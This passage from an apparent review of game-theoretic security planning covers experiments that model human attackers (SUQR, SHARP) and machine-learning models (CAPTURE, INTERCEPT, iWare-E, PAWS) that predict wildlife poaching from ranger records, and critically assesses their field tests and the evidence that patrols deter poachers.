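Nguyen and colleagues then compared the best plan against a SUQR attacker with the MATCH plan. They chose 22 payoff tables for which the two methods gave different plans. The two sides' payoffs were directly opposed in some tables and unrelated in others. At least 45 online players faced each plan.

They repeated the comparison with 27 security experts, all serving or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit, and with online players in a larger game of 24 targets and nine guards. The table below shows these results alongside the earlier ones for quantal response. A win means that the defender's average payoff was significantly higher at the 5 per cent level.

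| Players and game | Attacker model used against MATCH | Payoff tables | Model wins | No significant difference | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 8 gates | Quantal response, λ = 0.75 | 100 | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Online, 8 gates | Quantal response, λ refitted for each table | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Online, 8 gates | SUQR | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Experts, 8 gates | SUQR, weights from online players | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
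| Online, 24 targets | SUQR, weights from 8-gate games | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online, 24 targets | SUQR, refitted weights | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The result changed for two reasons. The more important was the change of formula, since quantal response had not won on a single table even when λ was refitted for each one. The other was fitting the weights to the game being played. In the game with 24 targets, SUQR led 8 to 3 with the old weights. Nguyen and colleagues refitted them to 388 choices from that game, which changed the coverage weight from −9.85 to −15.29, and the lead grew to 11 to 1. Weights from a small game were therefore useful in a larger one but not ideal.

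MATCH also improved when parts of SUQR were added to it. One version measured what the attacker gives up in units of S(t) instead of expected payoff. Another used SUQR to predict which of 100 values of β would serve the defender best. Against a version that did both, SUQR won only five tables and lost three, with 14 undecided. Most of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to have come from knowing what attracts people, and less from using that knowledge to predict their choices instead of to limit the defender's losses.

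The experts are the most interesting group, because critics of the earlier experiments had objected that students are not terrorists. They were somewhat closer to optimal than the online players, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfect. The SUQR plan gave the defender a higher average payoff than the DOBSS plan in all 22 tables, and the difference was significant in 19. This is good evidence that expertise alone doesn't produce an optimal attacker, though the experts were playing a short game and not preparing an operation.

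The experts' results against MATCH were much closer. SUQR had the higher average in half the tables, and real differences were harder to detect with only 27 people. The experts' own weights were −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, so they gave rewards and penalties more weight relative to coverage than the online players did. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a plan based on those weights. The case for SUQR over MATCH is therefore modest for a planner who has data only on some other group.

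### Attackers who differ and attackers who learn

Poachers return to the same park repeatedly, and rangers can revise their patrols as they find snares, so each period under one randomised plan is a round of a repeated game. A single set of weights may be too crude for a whole population of poachers. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) therefore proposed Bayesian SUQR, in which each attacker has his own three weights, normally distributed across the population.

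About 760 people had each played 25 to 30 online games, enough to fit weights to every individual. In choices held back for testing, the individual weights gave the target a player actually chose, on average, about 1.7 times the probability that a single set of weights for everybody gave it.

Rangers seldom have records of 25 choices by the same poacher. Sometimes they catch one who confesses where he set his snares, but most snares are anonymous, and three weights can't be estimated from one snare. Yang and colleagues estimated the distribution of weights from the confessions, then adjusted it to bring the predicted shares of attacks closer to those in the anonymous records. In simulations with three captures and 50 anonymous snares a round, this method did better than the maximin plan and better than using either source of data alone. The simulated poachers followed the model exactly, so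 the test could show only that the method recovers the weights when the model is true.

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, tested the models on people. Players took the role of poachers and chose one of 25 cells on a map of a park, where nine rangers each guarded one cell. They could see every cell's coverage, reward and penalty. In round one, everyone faced the maximin plan. After each round, the experimenters refitted a model to the choices so far and used it to compute the next plan. The five rounds took 2.3 weeks on average. Each model had its own group of players, and about 38 in each group finished.

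After round one, plain SUQR gave coverage a positive weight, 2.9 for one layout of the animals and 1.4 for another, which would mean that poachers were drawn to rangers. But the players had avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chosen those with low to moderate coverage. Kar and colleagues prove that the best plan against an attacker with a positive weight on coverage doesn't randomise. It guards the same cells every day and leaves the rest open.

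Kar and colleagues suspected that people don't perceive probabilities in a straight line, and replaced the coverage p in the formula with

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

When γ is above 1, the curve is S-shaped. With δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, the values fitted in one of the experiments, attackers treat coverage of 20 per cent as 12 per cent and coverage of 80 per cent as 92 per cent. Prospect theory predicts the reverse pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports a departure from prospect theory on this point. Once the model included the curve, the weight on coverage became negative, as it should be.

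The maximin plan probably contributed to the strange result too. It puts most of its coverage where most of the animals are, so after one round it is hard to separate the attraction of the animals from the deterrent effect of the rangers. The fitted weight on reward was negative in both layouts, which also suggests that the two effects were confounded in the data.

The players also reacted to the result of their previous attack. Of those who succeeded in one round, 75 per cent attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52 per cent of those who failed. Some of this gap may reflect habit, since people who always choose lightly guarded cells succeed more often and have less reason to change.

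Kar and colleagues built both findings into a model called SHARP. For each kind of cell, it takes the successes minus the failures in a round, divides by the total number of attacks, and averages the result over the rounds so far to give a score between −1 and 1. A high score increases the weight on animals and reduces the weights on coverage and distance. In the paper's worked example, a cell where every attack in round one succeeded becomes about three times as likely to be chosen, relative to a cell with a neutral record. For cells unlike any that players had attacked, SHARP uses the scores of the five most similar kinds. Because there is little evidence early on, it applies only a quarter of the adjustment after round one and the full amount only after round four.

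In round two, every model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin, although Kar and colleagues had given them all the S-shaped curve. On one layout, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with SUQR, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. SUQR later overtook maximin, but it needed all five rounds to make up its early losses on the first layout and never made them up on the second. SHARP was significantly better than the other models in every round after the first. Early losses matter a great deal in a park because a round can last months and the animals lost in it can't be recovered.

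Bayesian SUQR did worst of all, likely in part because the experimenters fitted a separate set of weights to each attack, whereas the earlier gain had come from people with at least 25 recorded choices. In a workshop version of the study, *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar and colleagues note that a model's performance may depend heavily on the algorithm used to fit it. The ranking therefore partly reflects the fitting methods.

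Kar and colleagues blame the early losses on too little variety in the data rather than too few recorded choices. In the first rounds, players had met only a few levels of coverage, so the model had to extrapolate how they would react to the rest. The range widened in rounds three to five, and SUQR improved markedly in rounds four and five. The number of recorded choices also grew every round, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. The mathematics of learning gives a stronger reason to think variety matters.

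### How many observations are enough

In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016) ask how many records a planner needs before she can trust a fitted model. They assume each record is drawn independently from a fixed distribution over patrol plans and the attacks that follow. They want the model's average prediction error to be within α of the error of the best model of the same type, with probability at least 1 − η. For T targets, the following numbers of records suffice, up to a constant factor.

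| Type of model | Records sufficient |
|---|---|
| SUQR with three shared weights | (1/α²) × (log(1/η) + log(T/α)) |
| SUQR with a separate constant for each target | (1/α²) × (log(1/η) + T log(T/α)) |
| Any response that changes smoothly with coverage | (1/α²) × (log(1/η) + T^(T+1)/α^T) |

For both forms of SUQR, halving the error takes roughly four times as many records, and adding targets requires few extra records. The flexible model can describe almost any attacker, but the last term in its upper limit on the records needed is 10²¹ with only ten targets and α = 0.1. Because these are all upper limits, less data may be enough in practice. The flexible model predicted online players' choices less accurately than SUQR did, with about 40 attacks per plan.

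All three results measure error on the same mix of plans that produced the data. If the rangers had used only one poor plan, ten thousand attacks would let a model predict the response to that plan almost perfectly, but the planner would still know nothing about how poachers would respond to a better one. To guarantee a good payoff, Sinha and colleagues must also assume that the data include plans close to the truly best plan and others close to the plan that the model recommends. Since nobody knows the best plan in advance, they advise collecting attacks against many different plans instead of many attacks against a few.

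Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming more about the attacker. In their model, the attractiveness of target t is linear in its coverage c(t), u(t) = w(t) × c(t) + k(t), where the slope w(t) and constant k(t) can differ between targets. Attack probabilities are proportional to exp(u(t)). The logarithm of the ratio between two targets' attack probabilities is then the difference between their values of u, so with n targets, the attack shares under one plan give n − 1 linear equations.

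There are 2n − 1 unknowns, because adding the same amount to every constant changes nothing, so one constant can be set to zero. Two plans give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few. Three plans give enough for the planner to solve for all the slopes and constants directly. The plans don't have to be good, because a straight line fitted to poor plans also predicts the response to better ones.

The attack shares are only estimates, so each plan needs enough attacks. The number required grows with

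(1/ρ) × (1/(ε × ν × κ))² × log(n/η),

where ε is the permitted error in u, ρ is the smallest probability with which attackers choose any target, and η is again the permitted chance of failure. The other two terms measure how different the plans are. ν is the smallest gap in coverage between any two plans at the same target, and κ is close to zero when the three plans are related in a way that makes the equations nearly redundant. Targets that attackers seldom choose and plans that resemble each other both push the number up. If ε is at most 1/4 and the defender's payoffs run from −1 to 1, the plan computed from the learned model falls short of the best by at most 8ε.

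In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, about 2,000 attacks on each of three clearly different plans reduced the error in predicted attack probabilities to 0.02 or less. Haghtalab and colleagues also reanalysed choices from experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Kar and colleagues, which had five plans for each payoff table. They fitted the model once to the three most different plans and once to the three most similar. The more varied data gave better predictions in 19 of 22 tables from the first set of experiments and 7 of 8 from the second. Each game had only 30 to 50 choices, and there were no significance tests, but the consistent pattern supports the view that the variety of plans matters separately from the amount of data.

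The two theories require different amounts of variety because they differ on how far a planner may extrapolate. Three plans suffice only if attractiveness changes linearly with coverage, and the S-shaped curve that Kar and colleagues fitted suggests that it doesn't. For curves described by a polynomial of degree d, Haghtalab and colleagues' method uses 2d + 1 plans. Some of these plans must give certain targets exactly the same coverage, a condition that records of past patrols are unlikely to meet. Haghtalab and colleagues' proofs also assume that attackers don't change their habits between plans, but Kar and colleagues' players did.

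Either theory is harder to apply to a park than to the experiments, where the planner knew the exact coverage each player had seen. Rangers' records show where patrols went but not the probabilities behind them, so an analyst has to decide which patrols to treat as draws from the same plan. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest grouping patrols into a few long periods, such as a single winter, so that each period contains many attacks.

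## Poaching models learned from ranger records

Wildlife parks have long records of attacks, which the port of Boston lacked. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park had been logging snares, carcasses and campsites since 2003. Researchers used these logs to fit attacker models to poachers instead of online players. They soon dropped the quantal response formula, and eventually much of the game-theoretic structure as well. Unlike the designers of PROTECT, they could check their predictions against real attacks within months.

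### Snares that nobody finds

Many poachers set snares in a park throughout the year, but their number is unknown and rangers seldom meet them. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, only 111 of the 2,063 signs of poaching that rangers recorded between 2010 and 2016 were sightings of poachers, according to *Game Theory on the Ground* by Xu, Perrault and colleagues.

Analysts usually divide a park into cells of one square kilometre, about 2,500 of them in Queen Elizabeth. For each cell and each period, often three months, they record whether rangers found any sign of poaching and how many kilometres the rangers walked there (the patrol effort). Finding a snare proves that a poacher came, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that none did, because poachers hide snares in long grass and rangers see only what is near their path.

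Suppose two cells each have a 30 per cent chance of containing snares. Rangers walk 1 km in the first cell, where they would find existing snares 20 per cent of the time, and 5 km in the second, where they would find them 67 per cent of the time. They will then record poaching 6 per cent of the time in the first cell and 20 per cent in the second. A model that treats blank records as proof that there were no snares will rate the second cell more than three times as dangerous. If rangers follow the model, they will patrol the second cell even more, and their new records will reinforce the error.

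Finding no snares is also stronger evidence that a cell has none when rangers have patrolled farther within it. After 1 km without a find, the chance that the first cell contains snares falls only from 30 to 26 per cent. After 5 km, the chance for the second cell falls to about 12 per cent. Most of the models below are designed to use this difference.

### From SUQR patrols to CAPTURE

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, began as the SUQR-based program that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2014. That spring, researchers tested it for three days in Queen Elizabeth National Park. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) reports that one suggested route crossed a body of water, so the patrollers walked around it. In November 2014, patrollers on a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest could not follow the plan where the slopes were too steep.

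These trials tested whether people could walk the routes and did not evaluate SUQR's predictions of poacher behavior. Fang and colleagues rebuilt the route planner around ridgelines, streams and old patrol tracks, which animals, poachers and rangers tend to use. They kept SUQR, and the revised program went into regular use in Southeast Asia.

SUQR fitted ranger records poorly. It used only three or four features of each target, treated every snare as found, and ignored what poachers had done in earlier seasons. It also needed to know the number of poachers. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, replaced it with two linked models, one for attacks and one for detection. The probability of an attack on a cell is

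1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the rangers' coverage, whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period, and features such as animal density, slope, habitat and the distance to roads, rivers and villages. If there is an attack, the probability that rangers find it is

coverage × d,

where d depends on the terrain and is the chance of spotting a sign once rangers are there. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of a recorded find.

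Nobody observes the attacks, so Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights by expectation maximisation. This method uses the current weights to calculate how likely each hidden attack is, refits the weights to those probabilities, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting point, so they used 20. Fitting the model to a dozen years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park took almost 24 hours before they found shortcuts that cut the time to under four.

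The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell where rangers found signs of poaching above a randomly chosen cell where they found none. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For poaching of large commercial species such as elephants and buffalo, CAPTURE averaged 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. CAPTURE without its memory of past attacks scored 0.71, and ordinary logistic regression scored 0.57, so most of CAPTURE's gain seems to have come from modelling detection.

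Only part of that gain comes from knowledge about poachers. Rangers find more where they patrol more, and CAPTURE's detection model multiplies by patrol coverage, so a model can predict finds well partly from data on where the rangers went. But a planner wants to know where the snares are before deciding where to send rangers.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues examined CAPTURE's attack predictions separately and found that they could be almost useless. Sometimes the model gave 80 per cent of the park a nearly 100 per cent chance of attack. If rangers find few snares, there may be few to find, or there may be snares throughout the park that rangers rarely detect. Because CAPTURE was fitted to predict finds, it could overestimate attacks and underestimate detection without losing much accuracy. Kar and colleagues tried three repairs, including a simpler detection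 formula and a penalty for inaccessible places, but none worked.

### Decision trees, patrol effort and uncertainty

Kar and colleagues then abandoned quantal response models and built INTERCEPT from decision trees. A decision tree classifies a cell by a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether it is near a road and then whether it has many animals. INTERCEPT uses terrain, distances, animal density and average patrol effort to predict whether a cell is attackable. For training, a cell counts as attackable if rangers found signs of poaching there in any training year. The prediction is the majority vote of five trees. Two of the trees also use whether neighbouring cells appear at risk of attack, because poaching tends to cluster.

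In the test on 2015 data, rangers had found poaching in about 7 per cent of the cells. The published scores imply that CAPTURE flagged about 37 per cent of cells and INTERCEPT about 5 per cent. Rangers had found poaching in 13 per cent of the cells that CAPTURE flagged and 63 per cent of those that INTERCEPT flagged. CAPTURE caught 63 per cent of the attacked cells, compared with INTERCEPT's 41 per cent, but only by flagging over a third of the park. Predictions that cover so much ground are of little use to a warden with a few teams.

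The comparison probably overstates INTERCEPT's advantage. CAPTURE produces probabilities, and Kar and colleagues flagged every cell at or above the average probability, though a stricter cut-off might have improved its results. They also compared 193 model variants on two test years, so the best one may have done well partly by chance, and they removed the roughly 10 per cent of test records that contradicted the training data. Still, the gap in 2015 was large, and INTERCEPT had practical advantages. CAPTURE took about six hours to run, and wardens could read INTERCEPT's rules and judge whether they made sense.

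INTERCEPT had gone back to treating blanks, the records where rangers found no attack, as mostly reliable, though two of its trees used a reduced penalty for predicting an attack in those places. *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* (Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues, 2018) dealt with unreliable blanks more directly. Its method, iWare-E, trains a series of models on different parts of the records. The first model uses all of them. The second drops blanks from cells where rangers walked less than a small threshold distance, and the threshold rises with each later model, up to 7.5 km. Every model keeps all the finds, since a find is reliable however short the patrol.

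The planner enters how much effort she expects to spend in a cell, and iWare-E combines the predictions of only those models whose threshold is at or below that effort. The result is the chance that rangers will find poaching at that level of effort, not the chance that poaching is there. Because iWare-E doesn't need to estimate hidden attacks, it is much faster than the hybrid model that followed INTERCEPT. With decision trees, it took about three minutes on the Queen Elizabeth data, compared with nearly three hours for the hybrid model.

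The first version of the iWare-E paper reported AUCs of up to 0.93 and an improvement of up to 34 per cent. Gholami and colleagues later issued a corrected version whose abstract no longer gives the 34 per cent figure. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reported lower scores for the same parks and years, and improved how the models' votes were weighted. It also added Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where rangers travel by motorbike and very rarely find signs of poaching.

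| Park | Records with a find | AUC, trees alone | AUC, iWare-E with trees | AUC, iWare-E with Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda | 14.3% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 4.7% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Srepok, all year | 0.36% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Srepok, dry season | 0.25% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Filtering blanks by effort helped in every park. The last column gives the results after Xu and colleagues replaced the decision trees with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process assumes that similar cells have similar risks, and gives each prediction a variance that is larger where the log has few similar cells. The switch made no difference to the AUC in Uganda but improved it considerably in Srepok, although the dry-season figures there rest on only 76 finds in six years.

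Gaussian processes replaced trees mainly because their variance measures how uncertain each prediction is. Disagreement among trees gives a rough measure of uncertainty, but in Murchison Falls its correlation with predicted risk was 0.98, so it added almost no information. The correlation for the Gaussian process was −0.20, and its uncertainty was highest in the south-east of the park, where rangers had rarely patrolled. Planners can use this variance to distinguish cells that are probably safe from cells that nobody has checked.

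Two generative models from 2025 extend this work. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) describes the first use of a diffusion model to represent poaching behavior. Diffusion models, best known for producing images, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples. Here each sample is a possible pattern of poaching, so the planner gets a range of patterns that can take almost any shape, with fewer restrictions than a Gaussian process or a linear model would impose.

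*Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) returns to CAPTURE's idea of modelling poaching and detection separately. It uses flow matching, which learns to move samples gradually from a simple distribution to a more realistic one. Most flow models start from pure noise, but this one starts from a simple linear model's predictions with some noise added. This suits parks, which have too little data to train a large model from scratch. Even 20 years of logs may contain only a few useful years, since prices, staffing and access to the land keep changing.

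A more flexible model does not remove the ambiguity that made CAPTURE fail. If rangers have never searched a valley, their records cannot show whether it is empty or full of snares, so the answer has to come from the model's assumptions or from a patrol there.

### What the rangers found

For INTERCEPT's first field test, Kar and colleagues picked two areas in Queen Elizabeth, each of about nine square kilometres, where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had seldom gone. Rangers received GPS coordinates and patrolled the areas for a month, deciding for themselves where to search. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and one active snare.

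Altogether the rangers recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around these areas. Kar and colleagues describe this as ten times the average, but 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without those, the rangers found six signs, compared with an average of about two. The average was low partly because rangers had rarely looked there. The test shows that poachers used the two areas, but without a comparison area it can't show that the model chose better than a warden would have.

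The second round compared high-risk areas with low-risk ones. In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues used the hybrid model, which combined decision trees with a model of how poaching spreads over time and between neighbouring cells. They chose 27 areas of nine square kilometres, all within 5 km of a ranger post. Five were high-risk areas, where the model predicted attacks in at least half of the cells, and 22 were low-risk. Rangers did not know which were which. The paper describes an eight-month test, but the predictions that defined the groups covered only November 2016 to March 2017.

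Rangers found snares 15 times in the high-risk areas and 4 times in the low-risk ones. They made about nine times as many finds per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas. The park as a whole had averaged 0.04 finds per kilometre during the same months a year earlier, a third of the rate in the high-risk areas.

This result is less decisive than it looks because only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk areas had any finds. The published mean and standard deviation imply that one of the two high-risk areas had 12 finds and the other had 3. If risk level made no difference, at least two of the five areas with finds would still be high-risk about 22 per cent of the time. The model may well have found one real hot spot, but that is weak evidence that it can rank areas across a whole park.

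The iWare-E paper covers the same test with slightly different totals, 17 and 5, and reports p-values below 0.004 for each of three periods. In one period, rangers made a single find in the high-risk areas and none in the low-risk ones. By chance, a single find would land in one of the five high-risk areas 5 times in 27, a p-value of about 0.19. The reported p-values therefore can't be relied on as the results of a test on 27 separate areas.

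Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok, again without telling rangers the predicted risk. In Murchison Falls they used iWare-E with decision trees to choose blocks of four square kilometres at high, medium and low risk, all in places rangers had seldom patrolled. In Srepok they used Gaussian processes and chose five blocks of nine square kilometres at each level, leaving out the half of the park with the most past patrols. The park manager also asked for blocks near roads and in the core protection zone. The table compares the high-risk and low-risk areas in all the controlled tests. For the last two parks, a find is a cell where rangers found any poaching.

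| Test | High-risk areas | Low-risk areas | Finds per km, high risk | Finds per km, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, from November 2016 | 15 finds in 130 km | 4 finds in 322 km | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 finds in 72 km | 2 finds in 13 km | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 finds in 197 km | 1 find in 45 km | 0.09 | 0.02 |
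| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 finds in 104 km | 0 finds in 84 km | 0.13 | 0 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 finds in 72 km | 0 finds | 0.10 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues counted finds per cell visited in Murchison Falls. High-risk areas had the most in both trials, and the difference over the whole five months was significant (p = 0.01). But rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell as in each low-risk one, so they had more chance of finding something. Over the five months, they made 0.086 finds per kilometre in high-risk cells, 0.104 in medium-risk cells and 0.052 in low-risk cells. If finds were proportional to distance walked, whatever the risk level, differences at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time.

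Counting by cell ignores the extra searching, while counting by kilometre understates poaching in the high-risk areas, because a cell counts only once however many snares it has. The true figure is probably between the two, so the results from Murchison Falls offer modest support for the model.

The trials in Srepok gave the strongest result. Rangers spent similar effort at each risk level and found nothing in the low-risk blocks in either trial. In the first trial, the medium-risk blocks fell in between, with 0.04 finds per kilometre. Xu and colleagues report p-values of 0.023 and 0.007. Neighbouring cells in the same block often share a poacher, so the evidence comes from 15 blocks rather than over a hundred independent cells. Even so, the ranking held in both trials, in a park where ordinary decision trees had done no better than guessing in the dry season.

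Together, the tests give reasonable evidence that the models can tell riskier areas from safer ones. But every test counted only the snares that rangers found, so an area with many unusually well-hidden snares would still look safe.

### Whether patrols find more

Rangers in Murchison Falls put far more effort into the high-risk areas even though they had not seen the risk labels. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's predictions match expert knowledge. The match is reassuring about the model's accuracy, but it also suggests that the model may add nothing to what rangers already know.

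Showing that PAWS helps patrols find more would require comparing patrols planned with and without it, at the same effort. The tests above instead compared places that the same model had rated high and low. The closest thing to a direct test came from conservation biologists, who used a different model to choose three areas for rangers from nine posts. Finds rose significantly, according to Gholami and colleagues' field-test paper, so records can improve patrols.

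Some of the improvements reported for PAWS were calculated from the models' own predictions, not measured in the field. The iWare-E planner raised the predicted number of detected attacks by up to 150 per cent, and Xu and colleagues' use of uncertainty raised predicted snare detection by an average of 30 per cent. Xu and colleagues scored their plans with the same formula they had used to choose the best one, so the new plan was almost certain to score higher.

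The most striking field result is from Srepok, where rangers removed over 1,000 snares in the first month of the test, three to five times the two or three hundred a month they told the researchers they usually removed. There are several reasons not to credit the model with this increase.

- The test sent patrols to equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-risk blocks. Two thirds of the blocks were places where the model did not expect much poaching, so the patrol plan was not designed to find as many snares as possible.
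- Many of the finds were elsewhere. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells inside the test blocks over the first two months. At least 13 of the 32 cells must have been outside the blocks.
- The park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. If the usual figure dates from when there were half as many, the extra staff alone might have brought the expected total to between 400 and 600.
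- The test began in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that are impassable in the wet months. A typical month averaged over the whole year would be a poor comparison.

Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of the first Queen Elizabeth test, saying that factors other than the model may explain a rise above historical averages. Such factors may also explain the increase here, so the 1,000 snares are weak evidence for PAWS, although removing them benefited the animals.

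The researchers wanted to make PAWS available far beyond the test sites. Rangers in more than 800 protected areas in 55 countries record their patrols with SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, and in 2019 Xu and colleagues expected PAWS to become part of it within a year. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes PAWS as using SMART records to predict where poachers may go next. SMART's wide use gives PAWS a ready source of data and potential users, but it does not show how many wardens act on the predictions. Xu and colleagues also found that poaching patterns differ too much between parks for a universal model, so a model trained in one park cannot simply be reused in another.

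### What remained of the game

The designers of the Los Angeles airport program had refused to base patrols on where attacks had been most frequent, because an intelligent attacker would move elsewhere. Patrols planned with a model that learns from past poaching could fail for the same reason, unless the model also learns how poachers respond to patrols.

In SUQR, attack probabilities add up to one across the whole park, so if coverage rises in one cell, every attack this deters moves to another cell. CAPTURE calculates the probability for each cell separately, so more coverage in one cell can reduce poaching there without increasing it anywhere else. When researchers changed the formula, they went from assuming that all deterred poaching moves to assuming that none does, apparently without evidence for either.

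In Xu and colleagues' version of the game, each cell has its own poacher, who can attack that cell or stay at home. The predictive model includes the previous period's patrol effort, so it can learn that patrols deter later poaching. The planner then uses a mixed-integer linear program, as PASAQ did, to choose routes that start and end at a ranger post. It still assigns probabilities to the routes, and rangers can vary them from day to day. But the modelers no longer specify the poacher's payoffs, and the plan does not depend on his seeing this period's patrols before he acts.

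The defender's goal also changed. CAPTURE's planner scored patrols by the number of animals at risk from undetected attacks, so deterring poachers counted as a success. Later planners give rangers one point for each attack they detect and nothing for deterring one. Suppose that under light patrols, poachers attack a cell 40 per cent of the time and rangers detect half of those attacks. Under heavy patrols, poachers attack 10 per cent of the time and rangers detect 90 per cent of the attacks. Light patrols score 0.20 and heavy patrols 0.09, so a later planner would select light patrols, even though they raise the chance of an undetected attack from 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

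Xu, Perrault and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers find only about 10 per cent of snares. Patrols must therefore work mainly by deterrence, if they work at all. Before their study, the evidence that patrols deter poachers was mixed. One comparison of four protected areas found that more patrolling deterred snaring in only one, and weakly. Other studies found less poaching near ranger posts or in places rangers had often visited, but some of these didn't account for current patrol effort, so rangers may have found less poaching only because they searched less.

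CAPTURE's fitted weights on patrol coverage also suggested that patrols deterred poachers. They were negative in all six years from 2009 to 2014, but ranged from −0.7 to −17.4. Ten percentage points more coverage would cut the odds of an attack by 7 per cent with the weakest weight and 82 per cent with the strongest. The weights probably varied this much because the model couldn't separate the effect of patrols on poachers from their effect on detection, though poachers could conceivably have changed that much in a few years.

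Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Game Theory on the Ground*, using records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. They gave each cell its own level of attractiveness and estimated how current and past patrol effort changed the chance of a find. More current effort increased finds, as expected. More past effort reduced them in every version of the analysis. In Queen Elizabeth, raising effort by one standard deviation over three months lowered the odds of a find in the next three months by about 7 per cent. Raising it by one standard deviation over a full year lowered the odds in the following year by about 26 per cent.

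Past finds had a stronger effect than past effort. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that poachers rarely meet a patrol but do notice when their snares are gone. This is plausible, but the method may exaggerate the effect. It compares each cell with its own average over a few years, and a year with many finds raises that average, so other years tend to look low by comparison even if poachers don't react. This bias is strongest when there are few periods, and Xu and colleagues found the largest effects in the yearly data.

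Another reason for doubt is that the yearly analysis reports identical coefficients for the two parks, 2.159 on current effort and −0.306 on past effort. Most of the other results for Murchison Falls also nearly match a row for Queen Elizabeth. Two parks 500 km apart with very different rates of finds are unlikely to agree to three decimal places by chance, so the same data may have been used in both analyses. The tables also give no standard errors. It is safer to treat the study as suggestive evidence of deterrence from one park than as confirmation in two.

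Xu and colleagues also conclude that deterred poachers move to nearby cells. Their evidence is that an increase of one standard deviation in finds in neighbouring cells raised the odds of a find in the cell itself in the next period by 47 to 75 per cent, if those inputs were scaled like the others. They attribute this to patrolling nearby, but the variable counts past poaching finds, not patrol effort. Poaching clusters, as INTERCEPT's designers knew, so finds in neighbouring cells may only show that poachers are active in the area. One would expect the same result whether poachers moved away from patrols or stayed put and rangers had found only some of their snares.

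A field experiment could distinguish these explanations. Wardens could randomly assign extra patrols to some blocks for a season, then search the cells around every block with equal effort the next season. Finds should rise around the heavily patrolled blocks if poachers move, and fall inside those blocks without rising nearby if they give up. The controlled tests in Uganda and Cambodia already had most of the necessary organisation, but they varied the predicted risk of the areas rather than the amount of patrolling.

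## Planning when the attacker model may be wrong

Wardens still don't know whether patrols deter poachers or only move them elsewhere, but they have to plan next season's patrols. Planners at airports and ports knew even less about their attackers. Researchers have therefore looked for plans that work even when the attacker model is wrong. These plans differ mainly in how much the planner assumes about the attacker.

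### What can go wrong

An attacker model can be wrong in at least five ways.

| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker's payoffs | Experts record a pumping station as worth 3 to him when it is worth 3.2. |
| The coverage | A dog team leaves its terminal for an urgent job, or the attacker mistakes a passing car for a patrol. |
| A parameter of his behaviour | The planner sets λ to 1.5, but 0.5 would describe his choices better. |
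| The form of his behaviour | The formula moves every deterred poacher to another cell, but some of them go home. |
| His consistency | He changes his habits after a failed attack, or pretends to want something he doesn't. |

An attack on an unexpected target could come from any of these errors, so the planner often can't tell which one she made. Most remedies therefore start from an uncertainty set, a range of attacker models that she treats as possible. Write D(c, θ) for her expected payoff when she uses coverage plan c and the attacker follows model θ. She chooses the plan with the highest value of

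min D(c, θ), taken over every model θ in the set.

If the set of attacker models contains only one model, the defender plans against that model as usual. If the set allows every possible choice of target, the result is the maximin plan. A larger set makes the plan safer against unexpected behavior but less effective when the attacker behaves as expected.

### Assuming only that better targets attract more attacks

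One of the weakest useful assumptions is that the attacker strikes better targets at least as often as worse ones. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Monotonic Maximin*, build a plan on this assumption alone. Their uncertainty set contains every set of attack probabilities q for which

q(s) ≥ q(t) whenever A(s) ≥ A(t),

and the defender maximises the lowest value of Σ q(t) × D(t) over that set. She needs the attacker's payoffs to rank the targets, but she doesn't need λ or any formula for his mistakes.

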